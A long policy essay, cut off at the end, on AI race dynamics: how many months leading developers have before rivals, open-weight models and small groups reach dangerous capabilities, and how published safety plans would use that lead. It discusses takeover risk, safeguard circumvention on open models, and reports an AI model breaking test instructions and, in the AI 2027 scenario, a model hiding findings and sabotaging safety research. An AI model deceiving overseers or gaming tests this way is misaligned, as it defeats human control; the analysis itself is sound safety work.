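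*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that a few close competitors are enough for a dangerous race. It models companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. A company that speeds up improves its chance of winning the prize but bears only part of the added danger. In the model, the risk is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. A fifth company does not raise it further, because the companies are already putting as much of their computing power into research as the model allows. Under a common limit on research, the risk would be 6%.

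Gan set the model to give a 75% risk with three racing companies, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The comparison is still informative because Gan holds the danger at any given pace constant, which means the whole increase comes from companies racing harder. Almost all of it comes from the first few companies.

Six large companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord shows that the leading developers can reach an agreement together, but Gan points out that it requires safety audits and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

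Fear of the runner-up can also make careful people accept risks they would otherwise refuse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of a system if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), even a very large catastrophe wouldn't deter them. Both sides would suffer it whoever caused it, so it doesn't affect the choice between moving first and letting the rival do so.

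This conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh's result that a high enough risk makes racing unstable, but the two arguments are about different races. If the first move decides everything, a developer gains nothing by waiting to see what its rival does, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's game a developer that waits can still respond. Which is closer to reality depends on how much a developer can do in secret before its rival notices.

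The runner-up can matter even when the danger comes from many actors. Suppose the leader has 20 months before criminals get a capability, but only three before its main competitor does. It could spend the 20 months helping hospitals and banks fix their software, but if it fears losing customers, it may put its staff and computing power into the next model instead. A short runner-up margin can therefore keep the leader from using all the preparation time that the diffusion margin allows.

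Measures that slow the race can also shorten the diffusion margin. In Gan's model, companies slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their discoveries immediately, because none can then get ahead. But publishing would also help foreign rivals, as Gan acknowledges, and criminals and terrorists who could use the discoveries.

### When the first arrival settles the matter

Armstrong and colleagues end their model when the first team builds its system, assuming that the system will be so powerful that nothing the other teams do afterwards matters. On this view, the k-th actor never gets the capability, either because whoever controls the first system can prevent it or because the system has escaped control and there is nothing left to protect.

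How plausible this is depends mainly on how quickly AI would improve once it matched human abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses Bostrom's three categories for the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, which are fast (minutes to days), moderate (months to years) and slow (decades to centuries). A three-month lead could be decisive if the transition takes days. If it takes two years, a runner-up three months behind would be going through the same transition for most of that time, and smaller actors may catch up with the leader's early systems before the two years are over.

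To settle the matter safely, the leader would need to be fast, control its system, and be willing to use it to stop everyone else, including states with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats it as a key open question whether a winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage.

In Gan's model of two countries, the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on whether the first arrival ends the danger from both countries or the follower carries on to the end. If neither country slows down, the risk is 80% in the first case and 99% in the second. If the leader pauses for the 12 months it can spare and works on safety, the risk falls to 29% in the first case but only to 94% in the second. If both countries pause for two years, the risks are 7% and 79%.

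The second set of figures is especially bad because Gan assumes the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. But whatever the exact numbers, a lead over the runner-up is worth far more if the leader's success protects everyone from the systems that come later. Otherwise, the leader has made only its own system safe, and the other actors still have to make theirs safe or be stopped.

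The claim that the first actor to reach a capability determines the outcome is much weaker for particular dangerous abilities. Owning a model that can find software flaws or guide someone through making a pathogen doesn't give an actor the power to stop everyone else from getting a similar model, so the actors who get one later still matter.

### Which margin fits which threat

No single margin fits every danger. The table matches four threats to the margin that seems most useful for each.

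| Threat | Margin to watch | Plausible k | What ends the useful time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's misaligned system | Runner-up margin if the runner-up is careless, otherwise diffusion margin | 2, or the place of the first careless developer | A developer builds a system that it can't control |
| A rival state gaining dominance | Runner-up margin, measured against that state | Usually 2 or 3 | The state matches or passes the leader |
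| Terrorism with biological weapons | Diffusion margin | The place of the first group that is willing and able to attack | One group gets enough help to succeed |
| Mass cybercrime | Diffusion margin | Hundreds or thousands | Attacks outnumber what defenders can handle |

A misaligned system is one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The leading developers will be the first who can build such a system. Pilz and colleagues point out that even if those developers recognise that a model is uncontrollable and decline to use it, falling costs will let others build one. If the runner-up also declines, developers further behind will still eventually be able to build it.

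Whether a lead gives dominance depends more on who the rival is than on where it ranks. If the United States is worried about China, it doesn't help that a second American company is far behind the first. A state can also become dangerous before it catches up in general capability, if its model is good enough for a particular military task.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a multi-round survey of 272 experts, places the last two threats, AI-enabled cyberweapons and the misuse of AI for chemical and biological attacks, among the three most worrying kinds of dangerous capability. It also warns that containment becomes infeasible once such capabilities have spread. If so, any effort to contain them has to succeed before the diffusion margin ends.

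For biological terrorism, the useful time ends once one terrorist group is capable, but that group could be the tenth or the five-hundredth actor on the full list. Cybercrime, such as email fraud, usually allows a much larger k. But a flaw that lets one attacker shut down a country's hospitals is closer to the biological case, so no single value of k fits all cybercrime.

### How much depends on k

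The choice of k can change the answer as much as the rate at which costs fall. The next table uses the invented distribution of budgets from earlier, in which five actors can pay the original cost (N₀ = 5) and α is 0.7. The diffusion margin in years is then

(Tₖ − T₁) = ln(k/N₀) / (α × ln g)

| k | Margin if g = 3 | Margin if g = 16 | Margin if g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 months | 4 months | 3 months |
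| 100 | 47 months | 19 months | 13 months |
| 1,000 | 83 months | 33 months | 22 months |

Someone who thinks costs fall threefold a year and sets k at 10 gets almost the same margin as someone who thinks they fall sixtyfold and sets k at 100. The two can therefore disagree about algorithms and still roughly agree on how long the leader has.

If k is 10 and costs fall quickly, the diffusion margin is barely longer than a runner-up margin of three months, so it matters little which of the two a government watches. The distinction matters most when a threat requires many actors, or when the dangerous actors are rare and reach the capability late.

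The choice depends partly on how much risk to accept. If one newcomer in a hundred would use the capability for a catastrophic attack, there is an even chance that at least one of the first 69 would. In the middle column's scenario, the 69th arrives after about 16 months. But a government that will accept only a 10% chance has to be ready by about the tenth newcomer, who arrives after five months. Nobody knows the true proportion of attackers, and it probably differs between early and late arrivals.

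The analyst also has to decide who counts as able to obtain a capability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts potential misusers into tiers of technical skill, from people who only type requests to people who can alter a model's weights or develop new capabilities. The more skilled can get around safeguards and build a model into a larger operation, so they can use a partial capability that would be useless to a beginner. A count of everyone who has downloaded a model would include all of these people at the same time, although some might need another year, or a better model, before they could do any harm.

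Finally, k can change while the leader is preparing. If hospitals fix their software and keep offline copies of their records, they can withstand more attackers, so k rises and the deadline moves later. k can also fall, which makes the deadline earlier. A tool that lets one gang attack ten thousand targets at once makes that gang as dangerous as many ordinary ones, and a k that was sensible the year before would be far too high.

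## How long capabilities now take to spread

The formula for arrival times covers only actors who train their own models without help. Actors who download a model, steal one, pay for access or train on a stronger model's answers get the capability earlier, but how much earlier varies widely.

### Getting a capability without developing it

Open-weight releases affect the most people. In the earlier invented example, the thousandth actor got the capability 33 months after the leader when costs fell 16-fold a year. If one follower matches the leader after five months and publishes its weights, the thousandth and ten-thousandth actors both wait only five months.

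A release also ends the developer's control over how people use the model. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026) points out that people with the weights can often undo that training easily.

Release dates depend on business decisions as well as costs. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Moonshot still planned to publish the weights a week later, which would let other companies run K3 on their own chips. A developer that is short of chips may therefore have more reason to publish, and a forecast based only on training costs would leave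 this out.

A thief gets the capability on the day of the theft, perhaps before the leader has released the model to anyone. That date depends on the leader's security, so it can't be predicted from falling costs. Theft gives the capability to only one more actor unless the thief publishes the weights, which has the same effect as an open release. Running a frontier model takes a lot of hardware, so a state would gain more from a stolen copy than a small gang would.

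Paying customers get the capability as soon as the developer starts selling it, but only as much of it as the developer's safeguards let through. Counting them all would put thousands of actors at that date. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple ways of getting round the safeguards on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. These worked between 64% and 100% of the time, and none worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so an independent test would be more convincing. Even so, customers of a well-guarded service should clearly be counted separately from people who have downloaded a model.

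Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, mainly helps other developers. A follower still has to build its own model, but its costs fall faster than those of a developer working alone. The follower also needs access to the stronger model, so if the leader keeps that model to itself, the follower has to wait until it goes on sale.

### How much distillation helps

CNAS, the think tank that published Scharre's forecast, also published *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which studies Chinese developers' alleged unauthorized use of American models. The paper describes four ways a developer can use a stronger model: having it write training examples, tricking it into revealing its step-by-step reasoning, having it clean up data, and having it grade a weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A stronger model's grading matters more as tasks get harder. A simple program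 can check a sum, but judging whether a large piece of software still works after translation into another programming language takes a very capable model.

Most of the evidence comes from the American companies. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together exchanged over 16 million messages and replies with Claude. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. OpenAI also accused named Chinese companies, while Google described similar activity without saying who was behind it. All three compete with the developers under suspicion, but only these three companies can see the traffic.

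Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the exchanges with Claude contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's R1 model learned from about 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples. If the three companies took equal shares of the Claude data, each would have 8 to 21 times as much as that, which is less than the "orders of magnitude" CNAS claimed. That is still a lot of data, and it could be especially valuable if the companies used it to target skills such as software engineering.

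It is much less clear how much distillation improved their models. CNAS argues that capable firms in a fiercely competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake if distillation didn't help. This is a good reason to think it helps, but it doesn't show whether distillation saves two weeks or a year. A direct test would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders don't have the data. Chinese models also do relatively well in science and programming and worse on abstract puzzles. CNAS concedes that distillation could explain this pattern, but so could a decision to concentrate on skills that make money.

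Distillation spreads a capability most widely when a follower distils a leader's model and then publishes the weights of its own. Other developers can distil freely from the published model, and people who could never have trained one can download it.

### The lag on general tests

Researchers can estimate how long capabilities take to spread by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. For each major open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the day its weights became public with the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on a general index from Artificial Analysis.

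On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day afterwards because no better open model appeared. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Neither of Kimi's figures is the usual time a capability takes to spread. Claude Fable 5 reached Ergo's score of 323 in early June. Unless some other open model got there first, nobody could download a model that good until Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 148 days later. Open models improve in jumps, so a capability that one release narrowly misses isn't available until the next. A planner who relied on the 64-day figure would expect less than half the time the leader actually had at that level.

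To smooth out the jumps, Epoch AI averaged the lag over every day from January to late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, which is a lenient standard. If the open model's estimated score must be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises to six months.

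The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a similar estimate for Chinese models in a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

The evidence on whether the lag is getting shorter is mixed. Epoch AI's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by its measure the lag has grown slightly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks open models on another Artificial Analysis index. On that index, the lag peaked at almost ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, and fell to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026.

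*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, explains such swings as a cycle. A leading company finds a new way to make models much more useful and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. The analysis divides the history of language models into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own), with separate benchmarks for each. In each new period, open models took half as long as in the one before to match the period's first closed model.

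Three periods give only two halvings, and the people who chose where to divide the periods already knew what had happened. The result is also consistent with Epoch AI's. By the time an open model matches the first closed model of a period, the leaders have usually released better ones. Followers could match each period's first model sooner and still be just as far behind the latest models if the leaders are also moving faster.

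### The lag on hacking

General scores are a poor guide to dangerous abilities, so several groups have measured hacking separately. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need ten years' experience in security. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. This held at every level of difficulty, although only eight tasks were at the hardest level.

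AISI also built a simulated company network in which a model has to complete 32 steps in order. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI combined the two results into an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025.

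AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many more of them. But the network attack is closer to what a criminal has to do, even though the test had no defenders. The results don't show why GLM-5.2 stalled. It may have lacked a particular hacking skill or been unable to follow a long plan. If the problem was following a long plan, progress in ordinary office work could solve it.

AISI warned that its study's figures couldn't predict how soon open models would match two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. At first, open models seemed far behind. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results of joint British and American government tests. K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American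 models, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Yet K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index.

Three weeks later, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues concluded in September that models as capable as Mythos Preview had arrived, five months after Anthropic announced it. Anthropic benefits if people think its open competitors are dangerous, but others have reached similar figures.

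Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as the level of closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests that Epoch counted back from October. If so, the lag was about five months when Z.ai published the weights at the end of August, the same as Anthropic's figure.

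A single jump by the leader can make such estimates fragile. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. An open model that has matched Mythos may score only slightly higher than one that has matched the best models from just before it, but it has made much more progress.

Lyptus Research measured models' hacking ability by how long a task would take a human expert. The Decoder reports that open models were about 5.7 months behind the best closed models on Lyptus's 291 tasks. Since 2024, the length of task the best models can complete has also doubled about every 5.7 months, so an open model with that lag can do tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. That may or may not be long enough for a serious attack.

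### Why the figures differ

The lag for a single model depends heavily on the test. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in hacking. The table lists these results with the others for GLM-5.2 and, where available, those for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

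| Test | Lag of GLM-5.2 | Lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| General index from Artificial Analysis | 3.4 months | 2.2 months |
| US government tests, hacking | About 4 months | |
| UK government tests, short hacking tasks | About 4 months | About 5 months |
| US government tests, overall ability | About 6 months | |
| UK government tests, long network attack | Almost 7 months | Over 7 months |

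DeepSeek V4-Pro had the shorter lag on the general index but the longer one in both kinds of hacking test. On the network attack, it did worse than a closed model seven months older that wasn't at the frontier even when it came out. But hacking isn't always where open models are weakest. In the American tests, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, the opposite of what the British and American testers found for Kimi K3. A general score can therefore overstate or understate how far a model lags in hacking. A developer that trains specifically for a dangerous skill can also close a large gap in that skill very quickly.

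Shah's worry about tuning to benchmarks applies here too. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because open developers tune more aggressively to public benchmarks. This makes the published lags too short. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that in tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 succeeded at multi-stage attacks but broke instructions to reach some of its answers. Breaking instructions is a reason to distrust the model's score, but it wouldn't deter a criminal from using the model.

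The published figures also start counting too late, on the day a closed model becomes available. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company finishes a model three months before releasing it and an open model matches it four months after the release, the company has had seven months to prepare. Hospitals and banks that rely on the released model to find flaws in their software have had four months.

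AISI's tests probably have the opposite bias. The institute didn't optimize its setup for each open model, so a determined user could get somewhat better results, and the true lag may be a little shorter than it measured. Nobody has worked out how far these errors cancel out. For hacking, four to seven months is a reasonable planning figure, though anyone with software to protect is safer assuming four.

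### Who can use a downloaded model at scale

These lags apply to the best open models, which are far too large for most people's computers. Amazon Ergo's roughly 1.1 trillion parameters take up 550 gigabytes even at half a byte each, about 17 times the memory of a high-end gaming card. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models for a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Open models of any size were three months behind on average over roughly the same period, so being limited to home hardware may have added up to nine months to the lag.

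A computer that can run a model may still be too slow to run it at a useful scale. AISI allowed each attempt at the network attack 100 million tokens. At 500 tokens a second, a home computer would take more than two days to make one full attempt and over six years to make a thousand. A gang that wants to attack many targets at once will need to rent or steal computing power.

Renting a model can be cheap. At the developers' listed prices, a full attempt cost AISI about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the two Claude models. But DeepSeek V4-Pro doesn't get as far into the network as GLM-5.2, so someone with a small budget has to choose between a few attempts with a better model and many with a worse one.

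Money also affects how much a given model can do. In the Lyptus study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could manage tasks that take a human expert about three hours when it had two million tokens to work with, and tasks that take over ten hours when it had ten million. Two groups with the same downloaded weights may therefore have quite different capabilities, so a count of downloads probably overstates how many poor groups have the full capability on the day of a release.

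Some serious tasks are already within an individual's budget. Mozilla publishes fixes for security flaws in Firefox shortly before users receive them. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use these published fixes to attack six recent versions of the browser that didn't yet have them, for about $1,000 of computing each. That figure doesn't include the skill needed to set up the experiments. But a criminal with similar skills could easily find $1,000, so the cost of running the model is hardly an obstacle for this task.

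### The most dangerous tasks

The trend is unclear for the capabilities that matter most. AISI's figures suggest that the lag on hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, but they compare only a few models, and the older results are from internal tests. The figures also predate any open model comparable to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 seems to have followed Mythos Preview by about five months, which is within AISI's range, so one of the largest jumps on record didn't give the leader an unusually long lead. That is only one case, and the next jump could depend on methods that are harder to copy.

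None of the hacking figures covers biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities. A model might match the frontier on biology exam questions and still be unable to help a novice with practical laboratory work. The specialised biology models that Heim and Pilz mention could fall short of the frontier on exam questions but still help with the practical work. Until someone measures the lag on those tasks directly, a government that assumes four to seven months for biology is guessing, and can't know whether it is being too cautious or not cautious enough.

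## Plans that depend on one leader using its time well

Downloadable models have recently taken four to seven months to match the best closed ones at hacking. A careful leader therefore has to finish its most urgent work in that time, gain more time, or limit the harm that later arrivals can do. Five well-known plans for surviving the arrival of very powerful AI rely on some mixture of these. All five appeared before those measurements were published.

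### What each plan does with a lead

In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky hopes that at any given time the cautious developers and governments will together be strong enough to "contain" the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or by keeping those systems from causing a catastrophe. He doesn't specify a length of lead. Cautious developers would make their own models safe, warn others about the dangers and keep their weights secret. Once they had safe systems, they would deploy them urgently, so that a dangerous AI would have fewer security holes to exploit and face more competition for money and allies. Governments would watch for reckless projects and, in an emergency, might stop them with sanctions, cyberattacks or even military force.

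*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), is mainly about a lead over China. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety and a two-year lead would be healthy. The United States and its allies could then give up part of the lead for safety, perhaps by delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Once an American victory was certain, he would have the United States offer its rivals a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He considers a treaty before then fanciful, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months.

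The lead is much shorter in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario with two endings. An American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best model is working against it, while the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. In the "slowdown" ending, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain replaces the model with one whose reasoning people can read. The new model makes AI research 20 times faster, down from 70 times with the old one, and DeepCent catches up within two months.

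OpenBrain gets ahead again because the President forces five trailing American companies to stop their AI projects and sell it most of their computing power. This gives it half of the world's AI compute, five times as much as DeepCent. The United States and China eventually sign a treaty and replace their chips with new ones that can run only AI systems that obey the treaty. Kokotajlo and colleagues offer this as a forecast of how people might muddle through and don't recommend it.

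Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* is a playbook for a responsible company, which he calls Magma, that is within a few months of the frontier in early 2025. He thinks Magma should develop AI about as fast as it can until its models make AI software research roughly three times faster. He expects models before that point to be too weak to cause an extreme catastrophe, and he doubts that slowing down would persuade anyone else to do so. Magma's safety staff would meanwhile prepare for what follows, for instance by working out how to get reliable safety research from AI. After that point, Magma should join a coordinated pause if one is possible. Otherwise, it should automate its research if it is still among the leaders. If it is about to fall decisively behind, it should let itself be overtaken and put its remaining resources into safety.

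Greenblatt's Plans A to D differ in how much time politics allows. Plan A has strong international cooperation, in Plan C a leading company acts alone, and in Plan D the safety team can't stop its own company from racing ahead. In 2026, Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*, expanded Plan C in a rough draft that assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months. *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap* summarises the draft.

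In the revised plan, the company pauses when its models are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety work. It uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy and then lets them manage further development. It saves some of the lead because the models will also need time to proceed safely. Even so, Greenblatt and Larsen think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome.

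### When the later actors arrive

| Plan | Lead, and over whom | What happens to later actors | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | No set length, over all incautious developers | Cautious developers and governments contain them | Containment has to continue |
| Aschenbrenner | About two years, over China and other adversaries | An American-led regime limits what they can build | Lasting only if the regime holds |
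| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Two months over China, lost and then rebuilt | New chips leave them little computing power | A lasting treaty, if the chips work |
| Clymer | None required, but Magma is near the frontier | Safe AI helps them be careful and defends against them | A pause, or a handover to AI |
| Greenblatt and Larsen, Plan C | 1 to 12 months, over the next developer | The leader's AI decides how to deal with them | Depends on what that AI achieves |

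Only Karnofsky measures the lead against every incautious developer. The other plans measure it against the runner-up or, in Magma's case, at least against its nearest competitors. Karnofsky would worry even if making a system safe took just 10% more effort, because so many developers might skip the extra work.

Aschenbrenner knows that others will follow the leader. He observes that the cost of causing a given amount of destruction has fallen throughout history, and he worries about bioweapons cheap enough for terrorists. But a two-year lead over China does not imply the same lead over every other actor. If training costs fall 16-fold a year and the leader's first dangerous model costs $1 billion to train, a group could match it two years later for 1/256 of that amount, or about $4 million.

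He would stop such groups with a regime like the one for nuclear weapons, which American military power ultimately backs. But bomb materials have stayed scarce, while a regime for AI would face the growing burden of enforcement that Sytsma describes.

*AI 2027* relies on chip controls to deal with small actors. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect both countries to keep some secret data centres, but they argue that small ones couldn't compete with the large, monitored ones because AI research requires so much computing power. That is a good argument about who would win a race, but a group could release a pathogen without winning. In the story, one of OpenBrain's models can plan the creation of an organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. A secret data centre that reached the same level years later would still be extremely dangerous, even though it would have no hope of catching up.

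Greenblatt and Larsen sketch four ways to avoid a misaligned superintelligence after the handover. The leader's AI could find a cheap way to align powerful systems and share it with everyone, outpace all competitors, get governments to regulate them, or sabotage them. Sharing the method is the least coercive option and would prevent many accidents. But it wouldn't stop deliberate misuse, since a terrorist group could use the method to make its own AI obedient.

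Clymer also leaves much of the problem to AI. Magma needs only an automated researcher that is at least as trustworthy and capable as its human staff and can finish the work of building a safe superhuman system. This makes the company's task much smaller, but the lead provides only a delay unless the automated researcher finds a lasting solution.

### A six-month pause, month by month

Suppose a leader reaches a dangerous level of AI capability in month 0 and pauses for six months to work on safety. The runner-up is three months behind. A small group has a hundredth of the leader's budget, and the cost of training a model to that level falls 16-fold a year.

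The effect of the pause depends on where the runner-up's progress comes from. An independent runner-up does all its own research, while a dependent one gets about four fifths of its progress from the leader's discoveries, the share Gan inferred. In the table, the "next level" is the level the leader would have reached in month 6 without the pause.

| Event | No pause | Pause, independent runner-up | Pause, dependent runner-up |
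|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up reaches the dangerous level | Month 3 | Month 3 | Month 6 |
| Leader reaches the next level | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| Runner-up reaches the next level | Month 9 | Month 9 | About month 15 |
| Small group reaches the dangerous level | Month 20 | Month 20 | About month 23 |

A six-month pause takes the leader from three months ahead of an independent runner-up to three months behind. If the runner-up is careless, only the first three months of the pause are useful, because by month 3 the runner-up has a dangerous system and does not plan to wait.

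A runner-up that relies on copying the leader runs out of things to copy during a pause and catches up only as the pause ends. The leader regains nearly all of its lead soon after it resumes development. Greenblatt and Larsen discuss a similar case in which American companies slow down together and China advances mainly by using leaked American models and methods. They think that an early slowdown would then sacrifice almost nothing, and that American companies might do best to match the pace at which China would advance by default.

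A pause hardly changes the small group's date. The group learns partly from the outputs and methods of newer frontier models, which a pause delays. If this source accounts for half of the fall in costs on a logarithmic scale, as assumed in the last column, costs fall only 4-fold a year during the pause, which delays the group by three months. With an independent runner-up, the group can learn from that company's newer models instead, so the table shows no delay. Even if all progress stopped, including hardware improvements, a six-month pause would delay the group by at most six months.

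These dates all assume that nobody releases a model's weights. If the runner-up releases its weights when it reaches the dangerous level, the small group has the capability in month 3 or month 6. In 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview after about five months. If Anthropic had paused for six months after announcing Mythos Preview, a model equally good at hacking might have been available for download before the pause ended, although the pause might also have slowed Z.ai down.

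A six-month lead can still be very valuable if the leader's models can do safety research. Clymer calculates that if AI made this research ten times faster for eight months, the company would get more than six years' worth of research. Six months at the same speed would yield five years' worth. This is a good reason to save the lead until the models are strong enough to help, as Clymer recommends and as Greenblatt and Larsen do too.

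Unfortunately, models that can help this much may also be able to deceive the people who rely on them. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's model has mostly worked out how to read the inner workings of systems like itself, but it hides the results so that it can build a successor loyal to itself. A leader that paused with such a model and didn't notice the deception could spend the whole six months on research that the model was sabotaging.

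### Turning a few months into a large gap

The timeline also assumes that AI keeps improving at roughly its usual pace. If the leader's AI could do AI research without human help, a few months might be enough to build a huge advantage. The leader might then be able to protect everyone from the weaker systems that others build later.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that this could happen without new chips. Once AI can do all the work of AI research, a company could run many more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. They would improve the software, which would give the company more or better researchers on the same hardware, and so on. But further improvements would tend to be harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easiest ones first.

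Which force wins depends on the returns to research. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. If the number of automated researchers grows in line with software efficiency, then in a simple version of the model each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. With r at 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long. If the first one takes two months, ten of them take under seven months and make the software about a thousand times as efficient. With r at 1, ten doublings take 20 months. With r at 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, and ten take 170 years.

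Eth and Davidson estimate the returns by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. They cite image recognition, where the computing needed to run the best programs fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so r is probably above 1 and progress would accelerate.

Eth and Davidson examine two bottlenecks. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many they can run at once. Training a new model can also take months. If it takes three months, even brilliant researchers can train only four generations a year, one after another. Eth and Davidson expect both bottlenecks to slow progress but think an intelligence explosion could still happen, because better algorithms have also reduced the computing power needed for experiments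 and training runs in the past. A company could then run more experiments on the same chips and do shorter training runs.

The historical evidence may make r look higher than it would be on fixed hardware. Computing power for experiments grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to their effort may have come from the extra compute. Gundlach and colleagues also found that most of the efficiency gains they measured came from methods whose benefits increased with scale, and a company with a fixed number of chips couldn't keep getting more from those methods. The acceleration is therefore plausible, but a plan shouldn't depend on it.

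Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an avowedly speculative post, suggests how large the gap could be. It measures progress in effective compute, or how much more computing power the old methods would need to produce the same improvement. Its median guess is a millionfold increase in the first year after full automation, or about five years of ordinary progress. The company would start the year with the equivalent of a million top researchers and end it with the equivalent of four billion, each far better than any human.

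If that progress came at a steady rate, each month would bring about a threefold increase in effective compute. A three-month lead would then mean roughly a 30-fold advantage, equal to 15 months of progress at the old pace. A runner-up still only three months behind would therefore have a much less capable system. Small groups without automated researchers would fall much further behind.

But a leader can't use the same months both to open this gap and to pause. Caution can also slow the research. OpenBrain's safer model takes a month to make the progress that its dangerous predecessor would have made in about nine days. A leader that skips the caution may lose control of its models. Redwood Research thinks a company that went as fast as possible and made little effort to control its models would have perhaps a 10–20% chance of avoiding egregious security failures, even with strong protection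 against human thieves.

### The same research makes catching up cheaper

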